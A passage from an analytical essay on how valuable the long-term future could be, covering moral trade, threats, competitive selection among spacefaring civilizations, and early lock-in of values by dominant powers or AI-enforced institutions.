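The range is wide, and we have little evidence about which row is right. Few people today care what happens in distant galaxies, and those who do are unusually altruistic, which favors the lower rows. But very rich people may satisfy all their other wants and start competing for galaxies, and long reflection might make linear views more common. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the factor of ten a rough guess and don't derive it.

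The 1% estimate also depends on the altruists agreeing with each other. If only one altruist in ten reaches the correct view, the estimate falls to 0.1%. But other people's uses of the galaxies may have some value. If they are 5% as good as the best use, the total rises from 1% to about 6%, and most of it comes from people who aren't trying to do what is best.

In the discussion of Forethought's summary, OscarD and MacAskill agree that, because of trade, having 10% of the world's power in good hands is less than ten times as good as having 1%. This makes sense when the other groups are easily satisfied, since even a very small group can get most of what it wants by trading with them. In the example with linear preferences, though, ten times the power brings roughly ten times the value.

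### Goods that everyone values a little

The rule for altruists treats people as either altruistic or not, but most people care at least a little about things other than themselves. Forethought's work on moral public goods (things that many people want to exist for moral reasons) suggests that this concern could matter a great deal.

In a simple example, a million people each own a galaxy. Each can fill it with copies of themselves, which is worth 1,000 to that person and nothing to anyone else. Or they can fill it with something everyone values, such as civilizations of happy people, which is worth 1 to each of the million. Acting alone, everyone chooses the copies and gets 1,000. If they all choose the shared good instead, everyone gets 1,000,000, a thousand times as much. This gain doesn't require anyone to become less selfish or to stop having linear preferences.

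The deal works only if enough people take part. In this example, if fewer than 1,000 did, each would do better to keep making copies. A more detailed model has ten billion people with $10,000 each. They first buy basic goods, and they value a dollar spent on their own projects five billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good. Without coordination, they spend $4 trillion on basics, $96 trillion on their own projects and nothing on the shared good. With coordination, they spend $1 trillion on basics and $99 trillion on the shared good, because when each person gives up a dollar, ten billion dollars goes to the shared good.

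Everyone would like to be the only one who doesn't cooperate. In the example with a million people, someone who makes copies while the other 999,999 cooperate gets 1,000,999 instead of 1,000,000. Governments solve this problem today by collecting taxes. A voluntary contract that takes effect only if everyone signs would fail if one person refused.

A contract that needs only 900,000 signatures could still succeed if some people refused, but it gives people little reason to sign. Suppose you think the number of other signatures is equally likely to be anything from 850,000 to 950,000. Your signature decides the outcome only if exactly 899,999 others sign. The chance of that is about 1 in 100,000, and you would then gain about 900 times what your own galaxy is worth to you. There is also about a 50% chance that the contract succeeds without you, in which case you would give up your galaxy for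 no added benefit. On average, signing gains you the equivalent of 0.009 galaxies and loses you 0.5, so you don't sign. Forethought adds that people might alter their own minds to stop caring about the shared good, so that nobody would expect them to contribute.

A more speculative solution, called evidential cooperation in large worlds, doesn't need enforcement. If the universe contains many distant beings who reason much as you do, your choice is evidence about theirs, so choosing the shared good over keeping your galaxy for yourself is evidence that they choose it too. This could motivate even a single ruler. But it works only for people who count such evidence as a reason to act, and decision theorists disagree about whether they should.

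None of this guarantees that people will fund the right good. They might agree on societies of happy humans when other minds could be much happier with the same resources, on harsh punishment for wrongdoers, or on leaving most of space empty. A nationalist who values the nation's benefit 100 times as much as humanity's would rather cooperate with a billion compatriots than with ten billion people worldwide. Coordination also won't increase what donors spend on shared goods if they keep giving a fixed share of their income however much good it does, as many seem to do today.

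I find this the strongest reason to think that the future could realize more than about 1% of its attainable value even with linear preferences. But the argument depends on effective taxation, or something that works as well, and on a shared good that is close to the best one.

### Deals made before the outcome is known

The parties may get better terms if they bargain early. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers deals made before or soon after artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. Suppose the United States and China each have an even chance of dominating the other. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. They could instead agree to take 5,000 each.

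The value of this deal depends on how much each side cares about additional resources. If every tenfold increase in resources is equally valuable, an even chance of 1 or 10,000 units is only as good as a guaranteed 100 units, because 100 is halfway between 1 and 10,000 on that scale. The deal gives each side 5,000 units, fifty times as much. If value is linear in resources, the gamble is worth 5,000.5 units and the deal is very slightly worse. Under either assumption, a side that knows it will win has little reason to share.

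Individuals could make early deals too. Someone with linear values could insure a more cautious person against ending up poor, in return for a larger share if people later auction off the stars. On average, this would give more resources to people with linear moral views, but also to anyone who simply wants a lot of galaxies. Ordinary bargaining also changes as people get richer. Many people who might settle for a comfortable life today might compete for galaxies once they have everything else.

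Distance is another reason to reach an agreement early. Tomasik calculates that if representatives from across our supercluster, a region 110 million light-years wide, met at its center, one round of talks would take 110 million years. Dividing up space before the first probes leave would be much easier.

Early deals have risks of their own. No authority can force the great powers to keep an agreement, and a country that could seize everything by breaking its word wouldn't care much about its reputation. The two sides might keep their strength balanced as they grow, or build AI systems that enforce the terms even against their makers, but nobody has tested such methods at this scale. People may also agree to terms they would reject after more thought. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* suggests limiting the share of future resources that anyone can stake and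 allowing people to cancel deals that were clearly misconceived.

Sharing power would also leave both sides able to hurt each other. In comments on the forum version, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), OscarD worries that rival powers in space might fight, threaten each other or waste resources in a race. He would prefer the two countries to build one superintelligence together and aim it at the good, which would avoid the rivalry but require much more agreement about what the good is.

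### What threats could do

If many groups can bargain over the future, they can also make threats. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat vast numbers of animals unless Bob hands over resources. Her threat makes the world worse by Bob's standards whether or not he gives in, whereas he could refuse an ordinary offer and be no worse off.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade, because both sides do better if the victim gives in than if the threat is carried out. Two well-informed parties might therefore always reach a deal. But the victim may refuse in order to deter others from trying the same thing, and the extorter may then carry out the threat so that people believe the next one.

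MacAskill calculates how much executed threats could reduce the future's value. Suppose people use 1% of all resources to carry out the worst possible threats and use the other 99% perfectly. If bads weigh the same as goods, the future is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, a loss of two percentage points. If bads weigh 100 times as much, it is worth 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01, slightly worse than extinction.

But the other 99% is unlikely to go to perfect uses. If people achieve only a fraction g of the value they could get from it, and bads weigh w times as much as goods, the future is worth 0.99g − 0.01w. The table gives the result for three values each of g and w. The calculations beyond MacAskill's two cases are new.

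| Weight of bads relative to goods | Rest achieves 100% of its potential | Rest achieves 10% | Rest achieves 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.98 | 0.089 | −0.0001 |
| 10 times | 0.89 | −0.001 | −0.09 |
| 100 times | −0.01 | −0.90 | −0.99 |

The loss looks small in MacAskill's first case because the future is otherwise perfect. If altruists control 1% of the resources and nobody else creates any value, the same threats cancel everything the altruists achieve, even when bads weigh no more than goods. If the rest of the future achieves 10% of its potential, the threats cancel that value once bads weigh about ten times as much as goods.

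Threats can also do damage when nobody carries them out, because people with good values may be less willing to threaten others and could lose most of their resources to those who are willing. They could pool their resources for a shared goal, but Forethought warns that this may make them easier to threaten with something they all hate. It still expects members to gain overall from pooling, though people who care mainly about preventing suffering might not.

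Laws against extortion might help, but it's hard to say which threats they should ban. For example, Bob can legally tell Alice that he will be miserable unless she gives him money, even if this distresses her. Research on the subject is thin, partly because writing about threats could make them more likely. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they have not looked into it in depth. Nobody has a well-supported estimate of how many resources would go into executed threats, so the 1% is only an illustration.

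### The verdict for each moral view

Forethought combines these considerations into a verdict for each type of moral view, assuming that a meaningful fraction of people hold the correct one and can bargain. The middle column assumes that carrying out threats uses a small but meaningful share of resources. "Jointly" means that a theory subtracts bads from goods before it applies the ceiling, and "separately" means that it does not.

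| If the correct view is | With executed threats | If people can prevent threats |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded, counts goods and bads jointly, and gives bads no great extra weight | Mostly-great future likely | Mostly-great future likely |
| Bounded, counts them jointly, and gives bads heavy weight | Mostly-great future unlikely | Mostly-great future likely |
| Bounded, counts them separately, with a limit on bads at least as large as the limit on goods | Worth zero at most | Mostly-great future likely |
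| Bounded for goods, counts them separately, with no limit on bads or a much larger one | Probably worse than extinction | Mostly-great future likely |
| Linear, without heavy weight on bads | Uncertain, and unlikely if groups want incompatible things | Unlikely unless groups want compatible things |
| Linear, with heavy weight on bads | Mostly-great future unlikely | Unlikely unless groups want compatible things |

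The last column seems too optimistic about views that count goods and bads separately, because threats are only one source of bads. In the earlier example of such a view, one part in 10²² going badly was enough to halve the value of the future, and neglect or cruelty could easily do that much harm. Trade would have to remove almost all of those bads too, and some people might demand a lot in return for giving them up.

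For many bounded views that count goods and bads jointly, bargaining could work very well. Their supporters need only a small share of space to get nearly everything they want, so others lose little by giving it to them. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse describes someone whose values everyone else can satisfy by giving up little, and who therefore expects a great future through trade. He thinks this position is less secure than it first looks but not hopeless.

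In Forethought's summary, MacAskill says that partial agreement and trade make the expected value of the future comfortably above 1%, if we set aside s-risks, the risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. He calls that a big caveat, and threats could reduce the expected value to zero. This would happen with a 90% chance of a future worth 0.1 and a 10% chance of one worth −0.90, the value in the table's case where the rest achieves 10% and bads weigh 100 times as much.

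## What would a future shaped by competition be worth?

A bargain can set the course of the future only if the parties can stop rivals from undoing it. If they can't, the practices that spread may be the ones that help people win. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls a future evolutionary, or competitive, if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. A compromise that leaves every side a little dissatisfied doesn't count, because the parties chose it. Markets and elections that people set up on purpose don't count either.

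### Change that nobody chooses

Assadi's main historical example is farming. A given area of land feeds more farmers than foragers, so farmers tended to win when the two fought over territory. Over thousands of years, foragers had to move away, take up farming or die. Early farmers were worse fed and more often ill than foragers. The writer Jared Diamond called the switch to farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi argues that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it.

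Modern countries seem to have more room to choose. Many restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, for example, although nuclear power is generally safer and looser rules might make them richer. Assadi gives two reasons why this freedom may not last. First, incomes are far above subsistence today, but if a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, growth must eventually stop and population can catch up. Second, technology now changes so quickly that a useful practice rarely has time to drive out the alternatives before conditions change, but it will have time if technology stops improving.

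In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) thinks incomes could fall very quickly once minds can run on computers. People today don't try to have as many descendants as possible, and children take many years to grow up. Digital minds could copy themselves almost instantly, and their population might double in days. Suppose it doubles every week while the economy doubles every four weeks. After four weeks, sixteen times as many minds share twice as much wealth, so average income has fallen by seven eighths. If this continues, minds that spend anything on leisure may soon be unable to pay for their upkeep.

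### A lower bound on the probability

Assadi names three conditions, any one of which might prevent a competitive future. A world government could ban practices that give their users an advantage but make the world worse. Strong coordination could do the same without a common ruler. In the 1970s, for example, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved over by one spot each day. They policed the system themselves. A strong defensive advantage would let a group ignore its rivals, because they couldn't take what it has. Some foragers on remote islands, perhaps including the Andamans, were able to keep their way of life as long as farmers lacked the ships to reach them.

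We can't count on any of these. Political units have grown larger, but no state has ever ruled the whole world, and a world state that lasted a million years would still cover only a tiny fraction of the time that Earth can support life. Better technology could help rivals verify each other's promises, but it could also help them cheat. The winner of a 2015 programming contest wrote innocent-looking code for a nuclear disarmament inspection that would accept an object with very little fissile material as a real weapon. In space, the expansion of the universe will eventually put groups of galaxies beyond each other's reach, but only after tens of billions of years.

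Assadi finds it hard to see how the world could avoid a competitive future if all three conditions fail. If it couldn't, there is a lower bound on the probability:

P(competitive future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither a world government nor strong coordination).

Assadi gives the formula but no probabilities. With invented values of 60%, 50% and 40%, the lower bound on the probability of a competitive future is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 12%. The true probability could be higher, because a world government might form and then collapse or fail to restrain competition. But the premise that a world meeting none of the conditions will become competitive may be too strong. If such a world still had a 10% chance of avoiding a competitive future, the bound would drop to 10.8%.

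The result is sensitive to how the conditions depend on each other. If each condition has an 80% chance of being met, regardless of the others, the bound is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. But whatever prevented a world government, such as deep distrust between great powers, would probably also make coordination harder. If coordination and defense each have a 60% chance of failing instead of 20%, the bound is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 7.2%, nine times as high.

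To get an overall probability, Assadi would multiply the result by the chance of avoiding extinction and AI takeover. F already assumes survival, so the result before that multiplication is more relevant to F.

### How much is lost, and how well the rest is used

Assadi leaves open how good a competitive future would be. We can split that question in two: what share of resources does the contest consume, and how much value does each remaining unit yield? On a linear view, the future is worth

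(1 − c) × q,

where c is the share consumed and q is the average value of what remains, as a fraction of its value in the best use. If the contest consumes 90% of resources and people use the rest half as well as possible, the future realizes 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%, of its attainable value. If the contest consumes only 10%, the future realizes 45%.

The average covers everyone who ends up with resources. If half of what remains belongs to people who use it perfectly, and half to replicators that create nothing of value, q is 0.5. q can also be negative. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011) argues that space colonization is more likely to increase total suffering than to reduce it, even if human values guide it, but doesn't estimate by how much. If the total were negative, a race that burned most of the resources would do less harm than one that left them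 intact.

On a bounded view with a low ceiling, the share consumed hardly matters. If only a tenth of the 10²² reachable stars were left, that would still be 10²¹ stars, far more than needed to reach the ceiling. The future's value would then depend on whether anyone uses some of the stars well and how much suffering the others contain.

How far competition lowers F also depends on what the alternative is worth. Suppose the invented 12% is the actual probability of a competitive future, and the futures people choose are worth 10% on average. If competitive futures are worth 5%, F is 0.12 × 5% + 0.88 × 10%, or 9.4%. It would be 8.8% if they were worth nothing, and 14.8% if they were worth half of the best. So someone who expects people to waste most of the future anyway should expect competition to lower F only slightly, if at all. If chosen futures were worth 80% instead, competitive futures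 worth 5% would lower F from 80% to 71%.

### What selection might remove

Selection can produce outcomes that would be very unlikely by chance. Forethought notes that wings evolved in animals more than once, although only a tiny fraction of possible genomes produce them. But wings spread because flying helped animals survive and reproduce. Selection would preserve the things that make life worth living only if they also helped those who had them compete, and Bostrom describes two ways in which they might not.

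In one scenario, digital minds outsource more and more of their mental work to specialized modules. A mind that can rent separate modules for arithmetic, language and running its affairs has little reason to keep those abilities itself. Minds that keep them anyway, because they enjoy using them, lose ground to more efficient competitors. Eventually the economy might be immensely rich but consist only of modules, with no conscious mind left to benefit from the wealth.

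In the other scenario, minds stay conscious but stop doing anything for its own sake. People enjoy games, music and friendship partly because those tastes helped our ancestors reproduce. If constant dull work succeeds best in the future, minds that do nothing else will replace all others.

Bostrom has several doubts about the hope that art and humor would survive as displays of ability, like a peacock's tail. Many animal displays serve to attract mates, and digital minds needn't reproduce sexually. Auditors might inspect a mind directly and certify its abilities, using far fewer resources than a display would. Some displays also have no value in themselves, as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by publicly destroying their wealth.

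Both scenarios depend on facts about minds that nobody knows yet. Bostrom allows that abilities might work best in bundles about the size of a human mind, for example because a mathematics module would have to fit the language module it works with. He says he isn't predicting either scenario, and he gives no probability. He claims only that past progress doesn't justify confidence that evolution will keep producing good outcomes.

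He also distinguishes between the minds we value dying out and their keeping what they have while others claim everything else. Bostrom thinks even the second outcome would be a disaster, because of the lost opportunity. That follows on a linear view, but if the difference humanity makes has a low ceiling, keeping just the Milky Way could be close to ideal, as long as the competitors create no suffering.

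People who value conscious, playful minds could pay to keep them in existence, but Bostrom doubts this would be enough. More productive rivals might rob these people or manipulate the law against them. Their descendants might come to want something else. And if a million people want such minds to exist, each may leave the others to pay.

But weaker groups don't always disappear, because thinking agents can form alliances. If a coalition could bind its members permanently, a weak group that joined the winning side in time would be safe afterward. Bostrom prefers to avoid the fight by creating a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. A singleton could tax the most ruthless strategies and subsidize valuable ones without falling behind a rival.

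### Racing first and building later

In 2012, Carl Shulman made the earliest argument Assadi knows of that good values can survive such a contest if their holders put off acting on them until it is over. Shulman imagines two civilizations that start spreading through space at about the same time from nearby places. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. If the Eudaimonians stopped to build good societies along the way, the Locusts would overtake them. But the Eudaimonians can expand at nearly full speed until nothing is left to claim, and only then turn to making people happy.

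Under this plan, the Eudaimonians' main handicap is the extra data their probes carry. A self-replicating probe already needs an AI, star charts and a vast library of technical knowledge, so instructions about what to do at the end might add a billionth to its data. Data is only a small part of the probe's mass, so Shulman suggests the instructions might slow it by a trillionth. Over 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind, much less than the random variation in distances between stars.

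This argument works only because the expansion of the universe limits the race, putting everything beyond some billions of light-years out of reach. If the race covered a trillion trillion light-years, the same handicap would leave the Eudaimonians a trillion light-years behind, and the Locusts could surround them. Shulman also thinks values needn't drift along the way, because probes can compare redundant copies of their instructions and correct any errors.

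These numbers are about speed. Shulman doesn't estimate what the whole future would be worth, though he notes that an even split without waste could be half as good as the Eudaimonians getting everything.

The waste could be large, though. Carrying instructions takes almost no resources, but suppose burning a galaxy's resources makes the next probes 1% faster. A civilization that refuses to burn any would fall 100 million light-years behind over the same 10 billion, so the Eudaimonians would have to burn galaxies too. Armstrong and Sandberg, in *Eternity in six hours*, find that launching a colonization project for the entire reachable universe would be relatively simple for a civilization that spans the stars. But reaching a galaxy before a determined rival could take far more resources than just reaching it. Hanson (2008) models colonists whose technology has almost stopped improving and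 is about equally available to everyone. Nobody can then get far ahead by inventing a better engine, so a group that wants more speed may have to use more resources.

Shulman answers that burning resources for speed helps only while there are still galaxies to reach, so the Eudaimonians can keep the last ones they reach. These can be a large share of the total. Suppose galaxies are evenly spread, and both civilizations burn everything they claim until they have covered nine tenths of the distance. The outer shell still holds 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, of the galaxies. If the Eudaimonians get half of these and use them perfectly, the future is worth about 14% of the best possible one. If the burning continues through 99% of the distance, that falls to about 1.5%. The result therefore depends heavily on how late in the race extra speed is still worth the resources burned, which nobody has measured.

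The Eudaimonians must also be able to keep the galaxies they claim. If Locusts can seize galaxies with few resources, the Eudaimonians will have to devote most of their savings to defense.

### Selection for patience

In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes two reasons for optimism. Ordinary people might bargain for what they want and create a world that is good to live in, or altruists might use their influence to make the world good. He expects altruism to grow because he argues that selection favors patience.

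Evolution produced animals with drives that led to reproduction, because animals couldn't make and follow plans for the distant future. Agents that can plan will gather resources and defend themselves whatever their final goals. Someone who wants a universe full of happy people and someone who wants one full of copies of themselves will therefore behave much alike for a long time. Selection can't easily favor one over the other, but it can favor both over people who spend their resources now.

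For example, suppose patient people own 1% of all wealth and reinvest their entire 5% return, while everyone else spends a little of theirs, so their wealth grows at 4%. Patient people would own half of all wealth after about 480 years and more than 99% after 1,000. But the economy would have to grow more than 10¹⁹-fold in those 1,000 years. Even light crosses only about a hundredth of the Milky Way in that time, so growth could slow down long before patient people own nearly everything.

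Christiano's rough guess is that, if bargaining succeeds, a mixture of humanity's long-term values would be perhaps ten times worse than his own, by his own standards, and probably not a thousand times worse. If his values are correct, that corresponds roughly to a q of 0.1. The future would then be worth about 10% of its attainable value if the contest consumed nothing and 5% if it consumed half.

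Patience may also favor the wrong people. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, tests the argument with the replicator equation, a standard model of selection:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

Here xᵢ is a group's share of the population, fᵢ is the rate at which it spreads and f̄ is the average rate. A group's share grows when it spreads faster than average. Suppose people who care about the long run and have good values start at 1% and spread at a rate of 1.5, while everyone else spreads at 1. They make up about 10% of the population after 5 time steps and 60% after 10.

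Crawford then adds a group of fanatics who also care about the long run but want something terrible. They start at 0.2% but spread at a rate of 1.8. The people with good values now peak at just over 20% and then decline. Continuing the equation to step 20 leaves them at about 1% and the fanatics at nearly 99%.

The result depends on the fanatics keeping their advantage. Crawford admits that this is implausible for any single group, and gives another case in which good values win without ever spreading fastest. Ten fanatical groups take turns spreading at a rate of 2 and spread at 0.8 the rest of the time, while people with good values spread steadily at 1.5. Each fanatical group averages 0.92 over a full cycle, so it loses in the long run. All these rates are invented, and Crawford concludes that we are too uncertain about the real ones to say whether the future will be good.

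The premise that people who care most about the future will influence it most may also be wrong. Crawford argues that people with good values may hesitate to act drastically, because they take large risks seriously and know they could be wrong about what is best. People who think only about the near term have less reason to hold back, and their choices can still have permanent effects.

### Rivals that good people can't copy

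In the 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, Joe Carlsmith separates two problems that the word "competition" can cover. In an arms race, both sides may prefer smaller arsenals, and a reliable agreement would make both better off. The same is true of a space race in which everyone spends resources they would rather use for something else. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology will help people reach such agreements. In the formula, these agreements reduce the share the contest consumes.

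An agreement doesn't help against rivals who want the waste itself. Shulman and Christiano both rely on what Carlsmith calls the "strategy-stealing assumption", that people with good values can do whatever their competitors do and differ only in how they finally use the resources. The assumption holds for a rival that wants to turn galaxies into paperclips, because that rival also wants some galaxies left at the end. Carlsmith's "locusts" value growth and consumption for their own sake. They might burn a whole galaxy for a slight gain in speed and feel that they had lost nothing, so they would have no reason to accept a deal.

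The assumption can fail in more ordinary ways too. People with good values may refuse to lie or steal. The most effective strategy might involve a workforce that suffers, which would defeat the purpose of winning. Good people may also need to protect frail biological humans, or spend resources to keep their successors' values from drifting when rivals don't care about drift. Carlsmith admits that he chooses the worst possible competitor from all conceivable ones, and real competition may never produce it. But he suspects that selection pushes toward such competitors, because agents that come to value power for its own sake may have an advantage.

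Even a world of Locusts might not be worthless. They would need advanced technology and probably superintelligence to keep expanding against capable rivals. If any agent that can model itself and the world is conscious, such a world would contain a lot of consciousness. It might also be a varied ecosystem instead of copies of one thing. Carlsmith is less hopeful about pleasure and beauty, and he thinks unrestrained competition could plausibly be very bad. He compares a Locust world to nature today, which some people admire and others find appalling. He gives no figure for the value of a Locust world.

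A commenter on the talk offers an estimate, which they say is very rough. They think there is perhaps an 80% chance that defense beats attack in space, so that whoever reaches resources first can protect them easily. Letting Locusts compete freely would then lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation, apparently because there is a 20% chance of losing nearly everything. This is a share of what the future would otherwise be worth, so a future worth 10% of attainable value would fall to 8%.

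This estimate may overstate how much strong defense would help. If the first arrival can hold a galaxy forever, being first matters even more, and groups that stop to think before launching their probes could lose most of the universe to groups that don't. Defense also doesn't protect against someone who wants to destroy resources instead of taking them. The same commenter gives a chance of around 40% that agents in our universe could trigger something like vacuum decay, a change in the state of empty space that would spread and destroy everything it reached. If they could, even a small group could ruin the future for everyone unless someone policed every inhabited region. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would need substantial limits on competition in any case, but he warns that whoever enforces those limits could become a tyrant or end growth and discovery.

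## What would a future fixed early by a few people or by AI be worth?

A power strong enough to stop ruinous competition could also impose its own values on the future. Past rulers did this only temporarily, because they died, their heirs wanted other things, and rivals or rebels undid their plans. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that advanced AI could remove all these limits, perhaps within decades.

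### How AI could make an early settlement last

MacAskill takes his definition of lock-in from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run course was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes are likely afterward. The feature can keep changing after lock-in. If either the United States or China came to dominate the world, its system of government might change many times, but the long-run future could still depend on which country had won.

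Institutions run by AI are the most important mechanism. Suppose a dominant power wants a constitution to last forever. It trains an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, and builds police and military robots that obey it. It keeps copies of the AGI in many places, so no single accident can destroy them all. The working AGIs will change as they learn, so from time to time the power loads the original and has it check that their goals haven't changed. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means. Two rival powers could enforce a treaty in much the same way, if each could inspect the other's AIs.

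Rulers could last too, since digital minds don't age. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A ruler who didn't want to live forever could design successors with the same values and subjects who sincerely approve of the regime, so the dictatorship wouldn't need a secret police.

Values could also become fixed without a dictator. Moral progress may depend on new generations who don't simply inherit their parents' views, and people who can choose the views of their children and their AIs might end that progress. Some people might alter their own minds, for example to make their religious faith immune to evidence.

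Meanwhile, fewer shocks would upset existing arrangements. Once people have discovered nearly every useful technology, no new invention can overturn the balance of power. A world government would have no foreign rivals. And if star systems are easy to defend, their first owners can keep them, so the rule for handing them out could decide who holds nearly all resources from then on. A "finders keepers" rule would favor whoever was most powerful when space settlement began, and an auction would favor whoever was richest. Settlement could begin soon after AGI. MacAskill estimates that sending small probes to every star system in the Milky Way, and to the other galaxies, would take only as much energy as the Sun emits in minutes or hours.

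### Why it could happen this century

Lock-in does not require all of this technology at the start. MacAskill imagines leaders who are very likely to stay in power for ten years, use those years to secure the next twenty, and use those twenty to secure forty more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks it may already be possible.

Whether the leaders succeed depends on how quickly their risk of losing power falls. Suppose they have a 90% chance of keeping power through each period, and each period is twice as long as the last. They need to get through 27 periods to last a billion years, and their chance of doing so is about 6%. If their risk of losing power instead starts at 10% and halves with each period, the chance is about 81%.

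MacAskill expects that many people would try to fix the future early. Rulers have often tried to wipe out rival beliefs, as when Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars of southern France that killed about 200,000 people. A rapid transition to AGI would add new reasons to try. Governments might build mass surveillance systems to stop terrorists from making biological weapons, and then find them useful against their opponents. Leaders who expect to live indefinitely would have more to gain from keeping power, even if they had no ideology to protect.

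On timing, MacAskill cites the forecasting site Metaculus, which in 2025 gave AGI a 77% chance of arriving by 2045. He estimates that the expected variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century, mostly because of things other than human extinction or AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible values are spread. In the simplest case, where the future will be worth either 0 or 1 with even odds, a fall of a third would mean that a well-informed observer in 2100 put the chance of the good outcome at about 79% or 21% instead of 50%. That would be a large change, but most of the uncertainty would remain.

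### Why early settlements might erode

Almost nothing that past rulers tried to make permanent has lasted, which suggests that attempts to fix the future would fail too. MacAskill answers that a roulette ball moves wildly while the wheel spins but still ends up in one slot. The analogy shows that a period of constant change can end, but not that ours will.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the future will be fixed early. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a response to MacAskill's earlier work, he says that permanent lock-in requires a power with stable values to take over and impose its will everywhere. He thinks this could come close to happening only if a single AI improved itself so fast that it left everyone else behind, and he is skeptical of that scenario. Even a power that ruled Earth's civilization for a very long time would meet expanding alien civilizations in roughly a billion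 years. The smallest stars burn for trillions of years, so what happens after that meeting could matter more than everything before it. However, if defense is easy in space, the early rulers might keep whatever they had already settled.

Very small risks also add up over time. A regime with a one in a thousand chance of collapsing each century has about a 37% chance of lasting 100,000 years and almost no chance of lasting a million. To have even odds of lasting a billion years, it must keep its annual risk of collapse below about 7 in 10 billion. We have no evidence from human institutions about risks that small.

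The AGI that enforces a constitution might drift as well. Its values might be spread across many habits of thought, as people's seem to be, and new experience could then shift them. Checking it against a stored copy of the original would catch some of this drift, but the copy would have to learn about the new world before it could judge situations its makers never imagined, and that learning could change its values too.

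These objections are stronger against the claim that a particular regime could last forever than against the claim that early events will matter. A dictatorship that lasted only a thousand years could still decide who gets the first claim on distant galaxies.

### One ruler or a hundred

The value of a future fixed early depends on who fixes it. Assuming there is no AI takeover, MacAskill and Taylor estimate a 14% to 25% risk that fewer than 20 people will gain control of almost all the world's resources. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) explores what he regards as a tail risk, that AGI concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic institutions.

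The number of people in control matters greatly on some moral views and hardly at all on others. The table illustrates this with a new example, not a published estimate. It assumes that 1% of people would reach the right moral view and act on it, that people gain power purely by chance, and that those in control divide all resources equally and don't trade.

| People in control | Chance that at least one holds the right view | Expected share of resources in the right hands |
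|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 1% |

The middle column, 1 − 0.99ⁿ, is the chance that at least one of the n people in control has the right values. It rises from 1% with a single ruler to 63% with a hundred. This column is the important one for an easily satisfied view, because one ruler in a hundred with the right values is enough for a near-best future if the other 99 do no harm. One percent of the 20 billion reachable galaxies is 200 million galaxies, far more than a near-best future requires on such a view.

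On a linear view, if resources that aren't used well are worth nothing, the future's expected value is 1% of the attainable value in every row. A single ruler has a 1% chance of using everything well, while a group of a hundred will probably use one or two percent of resources well, or none. Moral trade would favor the group, because a single ruler has nobody to trade with.

Real groups would do worse than the table suggests. People who seize power together tend to choose allies who think like them. If a group of a hundred were made up of ten circles, and everyone within each circle agreed, the chance would be 9.6%, the same as for ten people. People who want to rule the world may also be less likely to have good values. If only 0.1% of them would reach the right view, a group of a hundred would have a chance of about 9.5%.

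The same arithmetic applies to cruelty. If 1% of people would use some of their share to make others suffer, a group of a hundred also has a 63% chance of including at least one such person. This could be disastrous on a view that counts goods and bads separately, where a single star system of suffering might cancel half the value of the future. On such a view, one ruler could be preferable to a hundred, unless the hundred can stop each other from doing harm.

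### What a single ruler might want

MacAskill expects a dictator to do worse than an average person would with the same power. People who fight their way to the top are more likely to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. They can also avoid anyone who might change their minds. Some readers of Forethought's drafts were more hopeful about dictators. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, defends that view in *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* (2026). CEV stands for "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what someone would want if they knew more and had thought for much longer.

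Habryka thinks that rulers do many of their worst deeds to stay in power, and that a ruler who no longer had to worry about rivals could stop. In his view, most people, including dictators, have friends and family they love and would want a world full of happy people. A vengeful ruler might torture a few thousand enemies forever, but would have little reason to create trillions of copies of them. Habryka also doesn't expect much suffering as a by-product. He argues that the ideal cow for producing meat is a mass of muscle and fat that feels nothing. He is at least 90% confident that his conclusion holds for Putin.

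Several commenters disagreed. Thane Ruthenis argued that many people enjoy having power over others for its own sake, and rated a future under Putin as worse than extinction. A selfish ruler might also see no reason to fill the universe with happy people. He might instead save its resources to prolong his own life and keep only a small court, where terror could outweigh happiness. Others doubted that Putin would reflect on his values at all, since people rarely want to hear that they are wrong. Habryka accepts that most worlds in which Putin ended up in charge would be less thoughtful than the one in his argument, and says the argument doesn't cover them.

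A commenter on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* (2026), a reply to Habryka, guesses that about 1% of people have more sadism than empathy once free of outside pressure, and that the risk for a sole ruler is about 10%, because such people seek power. The commenter also looked at hereditary rulers who had lived under little pressure and judged that about half had ruled fairly well.

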